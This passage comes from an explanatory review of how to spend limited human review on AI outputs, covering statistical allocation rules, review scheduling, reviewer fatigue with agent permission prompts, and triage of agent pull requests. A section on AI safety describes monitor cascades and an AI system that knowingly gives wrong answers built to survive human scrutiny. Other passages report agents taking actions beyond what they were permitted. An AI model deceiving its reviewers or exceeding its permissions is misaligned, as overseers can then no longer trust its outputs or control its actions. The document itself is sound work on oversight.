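2. For each question, fit λ and calculate the variance that is left. Add a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for questions with few labels.
3. Multiply the result by the question's importance, divide by its cost and by the square of the number of labels it already has, and buy the next label for the question with the highest value.
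4. Update that question's estimates and repeat until the remaining budget might not cover another label.

Without the margin in step 2, the policy could treat a question as easy and give it too few further labels just because its first few answers happened to agree. A team that works in daily or weekly batches can redo the calculation between batches instead of after every label.

Ye and colleagues prove that the policy's expected error exceeds that of an ideal allocation, which uses the true variances, by at most a constant times ln *B*/*B*². The ideal error falls in proportion to 1/*B*, so the excess, relative to the ideal error, shrinks roughly as ln *B*/*B*. The proof assumes that answers stay within known limits and come independently from a population that does not change, and that no question becomes perfectly predictable. It does not specify the constant, so it cannot be used to calculate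 how large a budget must be to make the excess small. The experiments used a smaller margin than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

Ye and colleagues first simulated 100 questions that differed widely in how much human answers varied and how well the AI system predicted them. With 2,000 labels, the policy's expected error was 3.4% above the ideal, compared with 36.4% for uniform allocation with the same AI correction. The policy matched the accuracy of uniform allocation with 17.9% to 22.7% fewer labels.

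The savings were much smaller on real answers. Ye and colleagues tested the policy on 68 multiple-choice questions, each answered by at least 651 people and by GPT-4.1-mini imitating those same people. They drew repeatedly from these existing answers. With 2,000 or more labels, the policy needed 2.5% to 4.5% fewer labels than uniform allocation. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, uniform allocation was more accurate.

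This is partly because uniform allocation came within about 10% of the ideal, which left little to gain. The hardest question had ten times the variance of the easiest, but the ideal number of labels grows with the square root of the variance, so it needed only about three times as many. The policy also did badly on the 25 questions with only two possible answers. When the early answers to such a question were too one-sided, the policy underestimated the variance and bought few further labels while the estimate was still poor. Reviewers of AI output often give yes-or-no verdicts too, so the same problem could easily occur in code review.

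A sensible overseer would start with the same number of reviews for each class and wait for a couple of dozen reviews per class before shifting any between classes. After that, shifting reviews is worthwhile if the classes clearly differ. When Ye and colleagues assigned invented weights and costs to the survey questions so that importance, cost and difficulty varied together, the policy's error was up to 40% lower than with uniform allocation.

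The survey also shows how much of the spread can come from people. On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents' agreement with their own earlier answers averaged 0.817, not far above the 0.757 agreement between the AI predictions and the respondents. The policy collects more labels for a question regardless of whether the AI system or the people are inconsistent. In code review, an overseer who sees a large spread should first check whether reviewers agree with each other. If they don't, a clearer standard may help more than extra reviews.

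### Asking a person about part of a case

An overseer can also save time within a single output by having a person judge only some aspects of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, model this choice, which they call *dispatching*. An AI system scores every aspect of a case, a person judges a limited number of them, and a statistical model combines all the scores to predict the final decision. The problem is to choose which aspects the person should judge to make the prediction most accurate.

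Tan and colleagues measure accuracy by squared error. They show that the best choice is the set of aspects that, together with the AI scores, explains most of the variation in final decisions. A simple formula follows if the decision is a linear function of the scores and the same aspects are chosen for every case. For a single aspect, its value is

$$\beta^2 \times \text{Var}(H_\perp),$$

where *H*⊥ is the part of the human judgment that the AI scores do not predict, and β is how strongly that part affects the decision. An AI system that always scores originality two points too high leaves nothing for a person to add, because the statistical model can subtract the two points. One that gives every paper the same originality score leaves the whole human judgment unexplained, and then it is worth asking a person if originality matters to the decision.

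They tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. The aim was to predict each paper's average reviewer score on a ten-point scale, using aspects such as originality, clarity, evidence and ethics. When asked directly for an overall score, GPT-5-mini was off by 1.87 points on average, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A statistical model using GPT-5-mini's aspect scores was off by about 0.70 points. Adding human judgments on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, slightly better than the 0.481 from human judgments on all ten aspects without the AI scores. With two other AI models, adding human judgments on three aspects gave an error within 0.013 points of that all-human result.

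These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. A language model extracted the judgments on the ten aspects from written reviews, rather than reviewers judging each aspect separately, and the same reviews came with the scores the method was meant to predict. The 0.475 also uses the average judgment of all of a paper's reviewers, typically three or four. When Tan and colleagues used the judgments of one randomly chosen reviewer, predictions from two aspects plus the AI scores were off by 0.63 to 0.71 points, which was still better than using the same reviewer's judgments on all ten aspects without AI. In every version, the aim was to reproduce past scores, which can be wrong.

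The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: evidence for the claims, originality and significance, so a fixed checklist of those three would have done equally well. Other plausible ways of choosing did worse. When two aspects were chosen, picking those where the AI system was most likely to disagree with people added 0.08 to 0.14 points to the average error. Disagreement alone is a poor basis for choosing because people and AI can differ widely on something that hardly affects the decision.

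Tan and colleagues make no claim about how many hours dispatching saves. A reviewer has to read most of a paper to judge its evidence, even if nobody asks about its clarity. The same is true of a code change that takes an hour to understand. Dispatching should save more time when different people can check separate parts of an output, such as the legal and technical sections of a contract.

### Setting a minimum level of review

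All of these rules divide up a fixed amount of review. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, starts from the quality that an organisation wants and works out how much review it needs. Let *σ* be the share of outputs that the AI system gets right by itself, *r* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and *k* the share of outputs that people review. The share that is right after review is

$$\sigma + (1-\sigma)\,r\,k.$$

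Each review adds the chance of an error times the chance of catching it, as in the ranking rule but without harm or cost. To reach a target quality *t*, reviewers have to cover at least

$$k = \frac{t-\sigma}{(1-\sigma)\,r}.$$

In Azevedo's example, the AI system is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors, and the target is 80% correct. People then have to review 85% of the outputs. Reviewing everything would only bring quality to 84%, so no way of assigning reviews could reach a target of 90%. In such a case, Azevedo advises against delegating the task until the organisation has a better AI system, better reviewers or smaller subtasks. The formula assumes that reviewed outputs are no more likely to be wrong than the others. A good risk ranking would reduce the share of outputs that people need to review, but it could not raise quality above 84%.

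Azevedo also derives how much work of each kind to delegate. The model minimises a total oversight burden while requiring a certain amount of successful work, and the solution is proportional to

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sigma(1-\sigma)}$$

up to a cap, with a peak where the AI system is right 75% of the time. Azevedo's explanation is that reviewers rarely find errors in very good work and have to redo most of very bad work, so review does the most good in between. But the formula sets how much work the AI system handles under oversight, not what share of it people check. Read literally, it can mean delegating less of the work that the AI system does almost perfectly. This odd result comes from the way the model measures burden, which makes oversight most expensive where the AI system nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Azevedo takes that measure from information geometry (the use of geometry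 to study probability) and not from data on what review costs. The coverage formula rests on much simpler assumptions and is the safer of the two to use.

The model is more useful for deciding where in a process to review. Azevedo reconstructed a software workflow with 2,400 items. Code goes from an AI generator to a reviewer, then through three parallel checks to a merge decision. An error that the reviewer misses can affect all three checks, so Azevedo recommends improving the reviewer's stage before adding effort at the merge. At that stage, 62% of the work was right before correction and 90% after. A manager who saw only the 90% would trust the generator far too much. Azevedo calls this *masking* and recommends logging results both before and after correction. The ranking rule also depends on these logs, because its *p* is the error rate before review.

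Apart from the reconstructed workflow, Azevedo tested the theory on simulations built from its own assumptions, including a constant catch rate, yes-or-no outcomes and errors that are independent across stages. The simulations did not compare the model with other strong methods of allocating review, so they show that the mathematics is consistent but not that an organisation would do better by following it.

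### The same shortage in AI safety

Developers of advanced AI face the same allocation problem when they check their systems for dangerous behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed how a system could learn from a small amount of human judgment if it selected the right cases for people to judge. In a video game, a system might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen frames of enemy ships blowing up. People still supply little of what AI systems learn from. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the human oversight in fine-tuning, the later stage of training, as very small compared with the trillions of data points used in the earlier stage.

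*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for economising on oversight. An automated monitor that is cheap to run checks every output and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors that cost more to run, some of which may involve people. The monitor's uncertainty helps determine which cases move up. For training, Shah and colleagues propose using uncertainty to find the kinds of case from which the system would learn most. The plan therefore aims both to catch harmful outputs in use and to learn about the system's behaviour where it is least understood.

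An output can be very suspicious without being unclear. If the monitor puts the chance of harm at 95%, for example, the developer may block the output without review. The ranking rule assumes that an output goes out unless a person stops it. When outputs can be blocked automatically, review can also rescue good ones. If blocking a good output does as much damage as releasing a bad one, review is most useful at a 50% chance of harm, where either automatic choice would be wrong half the time. If releasing a bad output is far worse, automatic blocking should start at a much lower chance of harm, and review becomes most useful at a lower chance of harm too.

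Safety work is harder than ordinary review partly because an AI system may knowingly give wrong answers that stand up to human scrutiny, a case Shah and colleagues consider. The catch rate *r* could then be lowest for the most harmful outputs, and the monitor's estimate of *p* could be too low for them as well. More hours of the same kind of review would not help much in that case.

Shah and colleagues propose using AI to improve the review itself. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check an AI-written contract of several thousand pages, but a second AI system could point to a flaw in a few lines that a person can judge quickly. In the ranking rule, this raises *r* and reduces *c*. They cite an experiment by McAleese and colleagues in which people with AI critiques caught more bugs in AI-written code than people without them. They also warn that reviewers may come to accept whatever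 a persuasive assistant tells them.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that combining human and AI judgment works only if their errors differ and there is some way to exploit the difference. The same condition applies to the monitor. If it misses the same problems as the system it watches, it rates the dangerous cases as safe and they never reach a person. An overseer can get around this by sending some randomly chosen cases to people, whatever the monitor reports.

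### When error rates are unknown, rare or changing

An overseer who estimates error rates from a few reviews can easily drop a class too soon. If 5% of the outputs in a class are wrong, ten random reviews find no errors about 60% of the time. The estimated spread is then zero, so the Neyman rule would assign no more reviews to the class. Ye and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in one alternative to their policy, which explored at random but less and less often. It rarely returned to questions it had underestimated early on, and its error stayed about 3.5% above the ideal however many labels it collected. Setting a minimum number of reviews for every class is a crude but effective way to prevent this.

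The problem is worse under the ranking rule, because outputs with low estimated risk get no review at all. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random fraction of cases a full human review. Suppose a team does 80 reviews a week and uses eight of them, a tenth of its capacity, on outputs picked at random from those it would otherwise skip. After twelve weeks it has 96 such reviews. If none finds an error, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate among skipped outputs is below about 3%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm an error would do.

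This kind of sampling can't reliably detect rare errors. If one output in a thousand is wrong, it takes about 3,000 random reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. The Neyman rule makes this worse because rare errors have a small spread, so it assigns them few reviews. An overseer can correct for that by measuring the spread of harm instead of the spread of errors. Suppose one permission change in a thousand is wrong and does 100 units of harm, while one feature in five is wrong and does one unit. The spreads are then about 3.2 and 0.4, and permission changes should get eight times as many reviews as features. But the overseer has to estimate both the harm and the error rate for permission changes from judgment or other companies' experience, because the team's own early reviews will almost certainly find no such errors.

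In the study of conference papers, only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the human judgments on it hardly varied and the dispatching rule never chose it. Tan and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge, such as safety, privacy and legal compliance. Requiring a person to judge ethics added one question per paper and changed prediction accuracy by less than a hundredth of a point. For rare and serious harms, a fixed requirement is easier to defend than an allocation formula, because the formula would depend on a number that nobody has measured.

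Changing error rates are a problem even for an overseer with plenty of data. Suppose reviewers found ten errors in 1,000 outputs of one class. The developer then releases a new version of the AI system that is wrong 10% of the time, and the next 50 reviews find five errors. Pooling all the reviews gives an error rate of 1.4%, while the last 50 alone give 10%. Using only recent reviews avoids this problem but makes every estimate noisier. Ye and colleagues leave changes in the AI model or the population to future work.

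Azevedo's model treats the change as a steady decline and estimates how long a process can run before quality falls below the target. In the reconstructed workflow, quality started with a margin of 0.064 above the target and fell by 0.012 per period, so it would reach the target in about five periods. In the simulations, times calculated this way were about 20% too long. Real changes are often sudden, and a new model version can use up the whole margin in a day. An overseer can easily find out the date of a new version and respond by treating each class as new and returning it to the starting number of reviews. A gradual change in what users ask for has no such date and may first show up in random reviews.

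## Mathematical models: when to review, and how much one reviewer can handle

The rules in the previous section assign people to finished outputs and treat a reviewer's catch rate as fixed. But a person can also review an AI agent's work partway through a long task, so the overseer has to decide at which stages to schedule reviews. The overseer also has to allow for reviewers who miss more errors as their caseload grows.

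### Spacing reviews across a long task

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, study an agent that builds something in *T* stages, such as the sections of a web page, and a person who can review the draft at only *K* of them. The person knows what they want but has not told the agent all of it, because writing everything down would take too long. At each review, the person reads the whole draft so far and gives feedback, and the agent revises the draft before continuing.

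Luo and Ding look for the schedule that minimises the sum of two losses. *Misalignment* is the squared difference between each finished stage and what the person wanted, summed over all stages. *Inspection cost* is the effort of reading the draft, and it increases with every stage as the draft gets longer.

Between reviews, the agent drifts from what the person wants. Luo and Ding write the expected squared error of a draft made *r* stages after a review as ρ(*r*), which grows with *r* but does not depend on when the review took place. The next review corrects these drafts but leaves a share κ of the error, so if κ is 0.2, it removes 80%. Drafts made after the last review keep all their error.

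In the simplest version, the error grows by σ² per stage and reading costs λ per stage of draft. Let *d*₀ to *d*ₖ₋₁ (with *k* = *K*) be the gaps before each review, *d*ₖ the number of stages after the last one, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on the stages at which reviews take place. The total loss is

$$\kappa\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\frac{d_j(d_j+1)}{2}+\sigma^2\,\frac{d_K(d_K+1)}{2}+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i.$$

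Suppose the person reviews a draft after stages 5 and 8, so the gaps are five stages and then three. Moving the first review to stage 3 swaps the gaps. Misalignment stays the same, because there is still one gap of five stages and one of three, but the first review takes less effort because it covers three stages of draft instead of five. A long gap followed by a shorter one is therefore never best.

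Even gaps can often be improved too. If reviews come after stages 4 and 8, moving the first to stage 3 saves λ in reading but changes the gaps from four and four to three and five, which adds κσ² to misalignment. The move is worthwhile if λ is larger than κσ². Repeating this comparison shows that each gap should be longer than the one before by λ/(κσ²) stages, give or take one, as long as no gap falls below one stage. The gaps grow faster when the reviewer is more effective, because a late review then repairs most of what went wrong during a long gap.

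Luo and Ding prove more generally that the gaps before successive reviews never shrink when drift and inspection cost both increase. Equal gaps also satisfy this *nonuniformity principle*, despite its name. They also show that if reading costs nothing, the gaps should differ by at most one stage.

The argument for growing gaps also assumes that the reviewer rereads the whole draft each time. A reviewer who reads only what has changed since the previous review reads each stage once, however the reviews are spaced, so nearly equal gaps are again best if the time of the final review is fixed. Growing gaps therefore suit a report or a design that has to work as a whole better than code that a reviewer can check one change at a time.

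### The scheduling algorithm on a small case

The algorithm starts with one stage before each review and none after the last. It then adds the remaining stages one at a time, each to the gap where it increases the total loss least. Dividing everything by σ² and writing η for λ/σ², one more stage in gap *j* costs

$$\kappa(d_j+1)+\eta(K-j).$$

The first part is the extra drift, and the second is the extra reading the person has to do at every review from then on. One more stage after the last review adds *d*ₖ + 1 to the total.

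This example has six stages and two reviews, with κ = 0.3 and η = 0.5. The starting gaps take two stages, leaving four to place. The table shows the cost of adding a stage in each position, with the lowest in bold.

| Step | Before review 1 | Between reviews | After review 2 | Resulting gaps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | **1.0** | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | **1.1** | 2.0 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | **1.4** | 2.0 | 1, 3, 1 |
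| 4 | **1.6** | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2, 3, 1 |

The reviews come after stages 2 and 5, for a total loss of 7.2. Reviewing after stages 2 and 4, which splits the work into equal thirds, gives 7.8. Luo and Ding prove that the procedure always finds a best schedule for this version of the problem. Taking the step that adds the least loss each time works because every stage added to a gap adds more loss than the one before it.

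Anyone using the model has to supply κ and η. Luo and Ding suggest basing κ on how effective the reviewer feels their feedback is, which is little more than a guess. Moderate errors in these values may not matter much. With ten stages, three reviews, κ = 0.2 and η = 0.4, the best schedule reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 and has a loss of 11. A nearly even schedule (2, 5 and 8) has a loss of 12, and no review at all has a loss of 55.

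The algorithm's advice becomes odd when reading takes a lot of effort. If η is above 7 − 2κ in the ten-stage case, it puts all three reviews in the first three stages and leaves the other seven unchecked, even though the same formula gives a lower loss for no review at all. It recommends early reviews only because the user has fixed their number at three. An overseer who gets this answer should reconsider the number of reviews, or find a way to inspect the draft with less effort.

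### Tests of the spacing rule

Luo and Ding tested six review schedules on writing and coding tasks with ten stages. Five schedules had three reviews each and one had none. Language models did the work, gave feedback as simulated reviewers, and scored the results.

In the writing test, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the related-work sections for 40 papers accepted at the ICLR 2026 conference, working from only each paper's title and abstract. DeepSeek V4 Pro stood in for the human reviewer, treating the published section as what the person wanted, and also scored the final drafts for coverage and factual accuracy. In the coding test, DeepSeek V4 Flash built ten web pages, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed screenshots against a design document and scored the finished pages.

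Quality scores run from 1 to 10. For the writing test, reading effort is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) of the draft that are read. For the web pages, it is the sum of the stage numbers.

| Reviews after stages | Writing quality | Writing cost | Web page quality | Web page cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
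| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Three reviews at almost any time were much better than none. Their timing hardly affected writing quality; the five schedules with reviews scored within 0.2 points of each other, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. For web pages, reviewing after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored highest, but it beat the nearly even schedule by less than either schedule's standard error. The schedule 1, 4, 9, which also has growing gaps, scored half a point below the nearly even one.

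Luo and Ding point out that the schedules with the best balance of quality and cost all have gaps that never shrink. But this is also true of the nearly even schedule, whose gaps are two, three and three. Only the 7, 8, 9 schedule has gaps that shrink. The results therefore give some reason to avoid leaving all reviews until late, at least for web pages, but almost none to prefer growing gaps to even ones. The lower cost of early review is to be expected, since a draft is bound to be shorter at stage 1 than at stage 7. Because one model both gave the feedback and judged the result, it may have favoured drafts that followed its own advice.

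In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 participants supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. When participants found an error, they traced it back to the first wrong step and the agent redid the work from there. Zhou and colleagues chose checkpoints to minimise the expected total time, including repairs, and compared them with a single check at the end.

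The scheduled checks cut average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with one final check to 229. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but late errors took 4.5% longer to handle. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the benefit would be smaller with a more reliable agent.

Zhou and colleagues did not compare even and uneven spacing in people, but they found that each check took 38% less time with intermediate checkpoints, because participants had to think only about the most recent steps. So the time needed for each check need not grow with the length of the task. In their simulations, the best schedule also put checks close together wherever the agent was especially likely to make mistakes. The risk of mistakes is often a better reason to space checks unevenly than the length of the draft. An overseer may not know how fast an agent drifts,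 but will usually know that changing a database is riskier than writing its documentation.

### A reviewer who tires

The spacing model assumes that a reviewer removes the same share of error every time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse with use. A coding agent proposes actions such as deleting files or publishing code, and a program called a *guard* gives each one a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically. The guard *escalates* the rest, meaning that it sends them to a person to approve or reject. The reviewer judges the ℓth escalated action reliably with probability

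$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\times\max(0,\;\ell-C)\bigr),$$

where *C* is the number of actions the person can review before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard allowed it or because a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold for escalation makes the first failure rarer and the second more common. Total protection therefore rises with the number of escalations up to a point, then falls.

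Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, labelled by hand, of which 83 needed approval or blocking.

| Capacity *C* | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at the best share | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The peak comes long after the reviewer starts to tire. Escalating 64% means 80 reviews, eight times the capacity in the first row. This can still be the best rate because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, while the guard catches none of those it lets through. The 64% rate is not a target for other teams, because Turan chose hard cases. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, and ordinary work should contain far fewer.

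The fall after the peak depends on the order of review. In this model, protection falls because safe actions use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If the guard could sort the queue by risk score, highest first, lowering the threshold would only add cases at the end. Earlier reviews would be no weaker, and the reviewer would still catch some of the added dangers, so protection would never fall. An overseer can sort a day's pull requests this way, but sorting is much harder when an agent stops mid-task and waits for permission.

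Turan varied the capacity but not how fast accuracy falls beyond it, which can determine whether there is a peak. In an invented example, an agent proposes 100 actions and the guard rates 40 as risky. Of those 40, 20 are dangerous, and so are three of the other 60. The reviewer has a capacity of 25 and sees the escalated actions in random order.

| Accuracy lost per review beyond capacity | Dangers caught, 40 escalated | Dangers caught, 100 escalated |
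|---|---:|---:|
| 2 percentage points (Turan's value) | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 points | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 0.2 points | 19.9 | 21.7 |

Escalating everything is a serious mistake at Turan's rate, makes no difference at a quarter of that rate, and is the better policy at a tenth of it.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a different curve, in which simulated experts improve during a short warm-up and then decline slowly, then quickly, before levelling off. The researchers trained a system to decide whether an AI model or the expert should classify each image, taking into account how many the expert had already seen. They compared its accuracy, averaged over different divisions of work between the model and the expert, with that of methods that assume the expert's performance stays constant. On one set of images, planning around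 fatigue helped much more when the decline was steep. The system beat the best of these methods by 0.8 percentage points when the expert barely tired, and by 5 points when the expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images.

### How steep the decline is in practice

Turan states that the inverted U follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. Some of the most relevant measurements come from radiology, where specialists read long series of similar images. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls (decisions to call a patient back for more tests) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read without a break. That decline averages 0.12 percentage points per case, about a seventeenth of the rate Turan assumes. If the reviewer in the example above started at 78% and tired this slowly,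 reviewing all 100 actions would still catch more dangers than reviewing only the risky 40 (16.5 versus 15.1).

A much larger dataset shows a change even earlier in a session. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined more than 170,000 cases read by seven people at one English screening centre. The recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. This difference alone does not show that readers started missing cancers. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) explains that when vigilance changes over time, people may detect fewer real problems or raise fewer false alarms. The later reviews would be less safe only if readers were detecting fewer real problems.

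Turan's curve also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes at the start, and studies of people supervising AI agents cast doubt on this. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 96 of 238 actions (40%) that went beyond what the agent should have done, although each person saw permission prompts for only seven such actions. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the model probably understates how much danger gets through.

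In the same experiment, another group wrote permission rules in advance, so only some actions led to a prompt. These participants approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Their rules determined which actions reached them, so the two groups judged different mixes of actions, and comparing them does not show whether fewer prompts make people less accurate.

Some missed errors have little to do with workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in long records of an agent's steps.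 A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A shorter queue would not be enough to help reviewers who don't look for the evidence that would reveal an error.

A steep decline in the catch rate is most plausible for repetitive permission prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, have named *approval fatigue* as a core weakness, meaning that users get used to the prompts and approve them without looking. Some users switch the prompts off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classes 80 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files as cases of automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per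 session. For users who approved everything automatically, the catch rate fell to zero, below the 20% minimum that Turan sets. The reports do not show how common automatic approval is among people who had no problems to report.

Time pressure is a separate problem from the number of cases. Asking reviewers to work faster may lower their accuracy even if they aren't tired, as with the patent examiners described earlier.

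This evidence gives an overseer good reason to cut routine permission prompts, but not to cut careful reviews of varied work merely because a model predicts a peak. The overseer can measure the decline directly by running the test with known faults described earlier and comparing the share of faults reviewers catch near the start and near the end of a session. A few dozen faults would be enough to detect a collapse like the one in Turan's model. Detecting a fall from 78% to 66%, as in the mammogram study, with 80% probability would take about 200 faults at each end of the session, so a small team would need months of records.

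## Tests on past data: predicting which outputs need a human

To rank outputs before anyone reads them, an overseer has to predict something about each one, such as how likely it is to be wrong or how long it will take to review. A *triage model* makes these predictions from records of past outputs. Researchers can test such a model with little effort because the records already include the outcomes.

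### How to build and test a triage model

The builder starts with a table with one row for each past output. Some columns hold *features*, facts known when the output arrived, such as the number of changed lines in a pull request. Another column holds the outcome to predict, known only later, such as the number of review comments. A learning program uses some of the rows to look for patterns that connect the features to the outcome. The builder then has it predict the outcomes for the remaining rows and compares the predictions with what happened.

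The test is fair only if the features contain no information from after the time of prediction. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model by Dey and Mockus that predicted whether a project would accept a pull request. That model had an *AUC* of 0.94 with all its features, but 0.77 without those that change after the pull request opens. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case of the kind it is meant to find above a random case of the other kind, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Someone sorting new pull requests would get the 0.77, because the later values of the other features do not exist yet.

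If the builder splits the table into training and test data at random, the model can learn from July's pull requests and then predict June's, usually for projects it has already seen. Training on earlier outputs and testing on later ones is closer to real use. Testing on projects the model has never seen shows whether it would work for a team with no records of its own.

### Which pull requests take the most review

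Two 2026 studies tested triage models on AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced in 2025. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) used 33,707 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 projects. They added up the reviews and comments on each pull request and labeled the top fifth "high cost". Their features included lines added and deleted, the number and types of files, the length of the description, the agent, and whether the description contained a plan, which they detected from phrases such as "steps:".

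They compared the full model with a rule that used only the number of changed lines.

| Test | AUC, full model | AUC, size only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Later pull requests | 0.957 | 0.933 |
| Projects not used in training | 0.835 | 0.65 |

On later pull requests, sorting by size did almost as well as the full model. Size was much less useful in unfamiliar projects, where even a model that used only file paths did better, scoring 0.75. A language model that read the descriptions scored 0.52 in those projects, hardly better than guessing.

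If reviewers inspect only the fifth of pull requests that the full model ranks highest, they see 69% of the high-cost ones, compared with 20% if they pick a fifth at random. Sorting by size would probably find most of them too, because the two AUCs are close on later pull requests. The other features are more useful for distinguishing changes of similar size. Among pull requests of 124 to 324 lines, half of the model's top fifth were high-cost, compared with a third when Dao and colleagues ranked the same group by size. Among those under 51 lines, only 3.5% of the model's top fifth were high-cost, because short changes rarely attract much discussion.

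Pansuriya and colleagues included pull requests by people as well as agents. They removed information from after each pull request opened but did not split the data by date, so their test was easier than real use in that respect. Even so, their model predicted acceptance barely better than a rule that always predicts "merged". Its F1 score, which combines the share of merges a model finds with the share of its merge predictions that are right, was 0.958. The rule scored 0.957, because projects merged 92% of the pull requests.

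Pansuriya and colleagues report figures implying that projects rejected about 82 of every 1,000 pull requests, and that the model correctly identified only three or four of those 82. They still take the model's high F1 score as evidence that acceptance is predictable. Its AUC of 0.68 shows some ability to rank pull requests, which might help a maintainer choose what to read first but does not justify rejecting any automatically.

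They also tried to predict the number of comments and the time to merge. Their features explained 20% of the variation in comments and 12% in time, with average errors of one comment and 24 hours. These results look much worse than those of Dao and colleagues, but predicting an exact number is harder than picking out the top fifth, and a few very long discussions can dominate the variation. Time to merge also depends on when a reviewer is free, which none of the features measure. This kind of model can give an overseer a rough ranking of reviews by effort, but not a reliable forecast of how long a particular review will take.

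### Instant merges and abandoned changes

Dao and colleagues divide agent pull requests into two groups. In their data, 28.3% merged within a minute of opening. These were smaller than the others (a median of 68 changed lines, against 104) and less likely to touch important configuration files. The rest went through ordinary review, and projects accepted 68.7% of them. At worst, a maintainer wastes time requesting a revision that the agent never makes, which Dao and colleagues call *ghosting*. They count a pull request as ghosted if the project rejected it after human feedback and no new commit arrived for more than 14 days.

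The split comes mostly from one product, OpenAI's Codex, which accounts for about 98% of the instant merges. About 43% of its pull requests merged within a minute, compared with no more than 3% of those from Claude, Devin or GitHub Copilot. Hardly anyone can review a change properly in under a minute, so Codex's users either read these changes before opening the pull request or merged them unread.

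These merges also make the triage model look more useful than it is. More than a quarter of the pull requests never waited for a reviewer and had almost no time to collect comments. Ranking them as low in review effort raises the model's score, although no maintainer needed that prediction. A better test would cover only pull requests that stayed open long enough for someone to decide whether to read them.

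Ghosting was rarer than the two-group picture suggests. Dao and colleagues audited 2,364 pull requests with human feedback and found that agents had abandoned 3.8% of them, or about 90. This count excludes pull requests that stalled but stayed open. Agents were most likely to abandon large changes that touched many files and had no stated plan. But the triage model missed some small, safe-looking changes that stalled because the agent could not handle subjective feedback.

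Dao and colleagues advise maintainers to flag pull requests with more than 500 added lines, quickly reject complex ones that lack a plan, and close those that stay inactive for 14 days. The time limit takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Requiring a plan may help less than it appears to in the data, because an agent can easily add a "Plan" heading without planning any better.

### Why predicted effort is a poor guide to danger

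The number of reviews and comments on a change measures how much people discussed it, not how much harm they prevented. Suppose an agent deletes the one line that checks a user's permission, and a busy reviewer approves the change without comment. The change counts as low-effort in this data. A model trained on such records will rank similar changes low, and it will rank a harmless rewrite high if similar rewrites drew forty comments about variable names. If the overseer uses this ranking to decide what people read, the next deleted check will go through unread.

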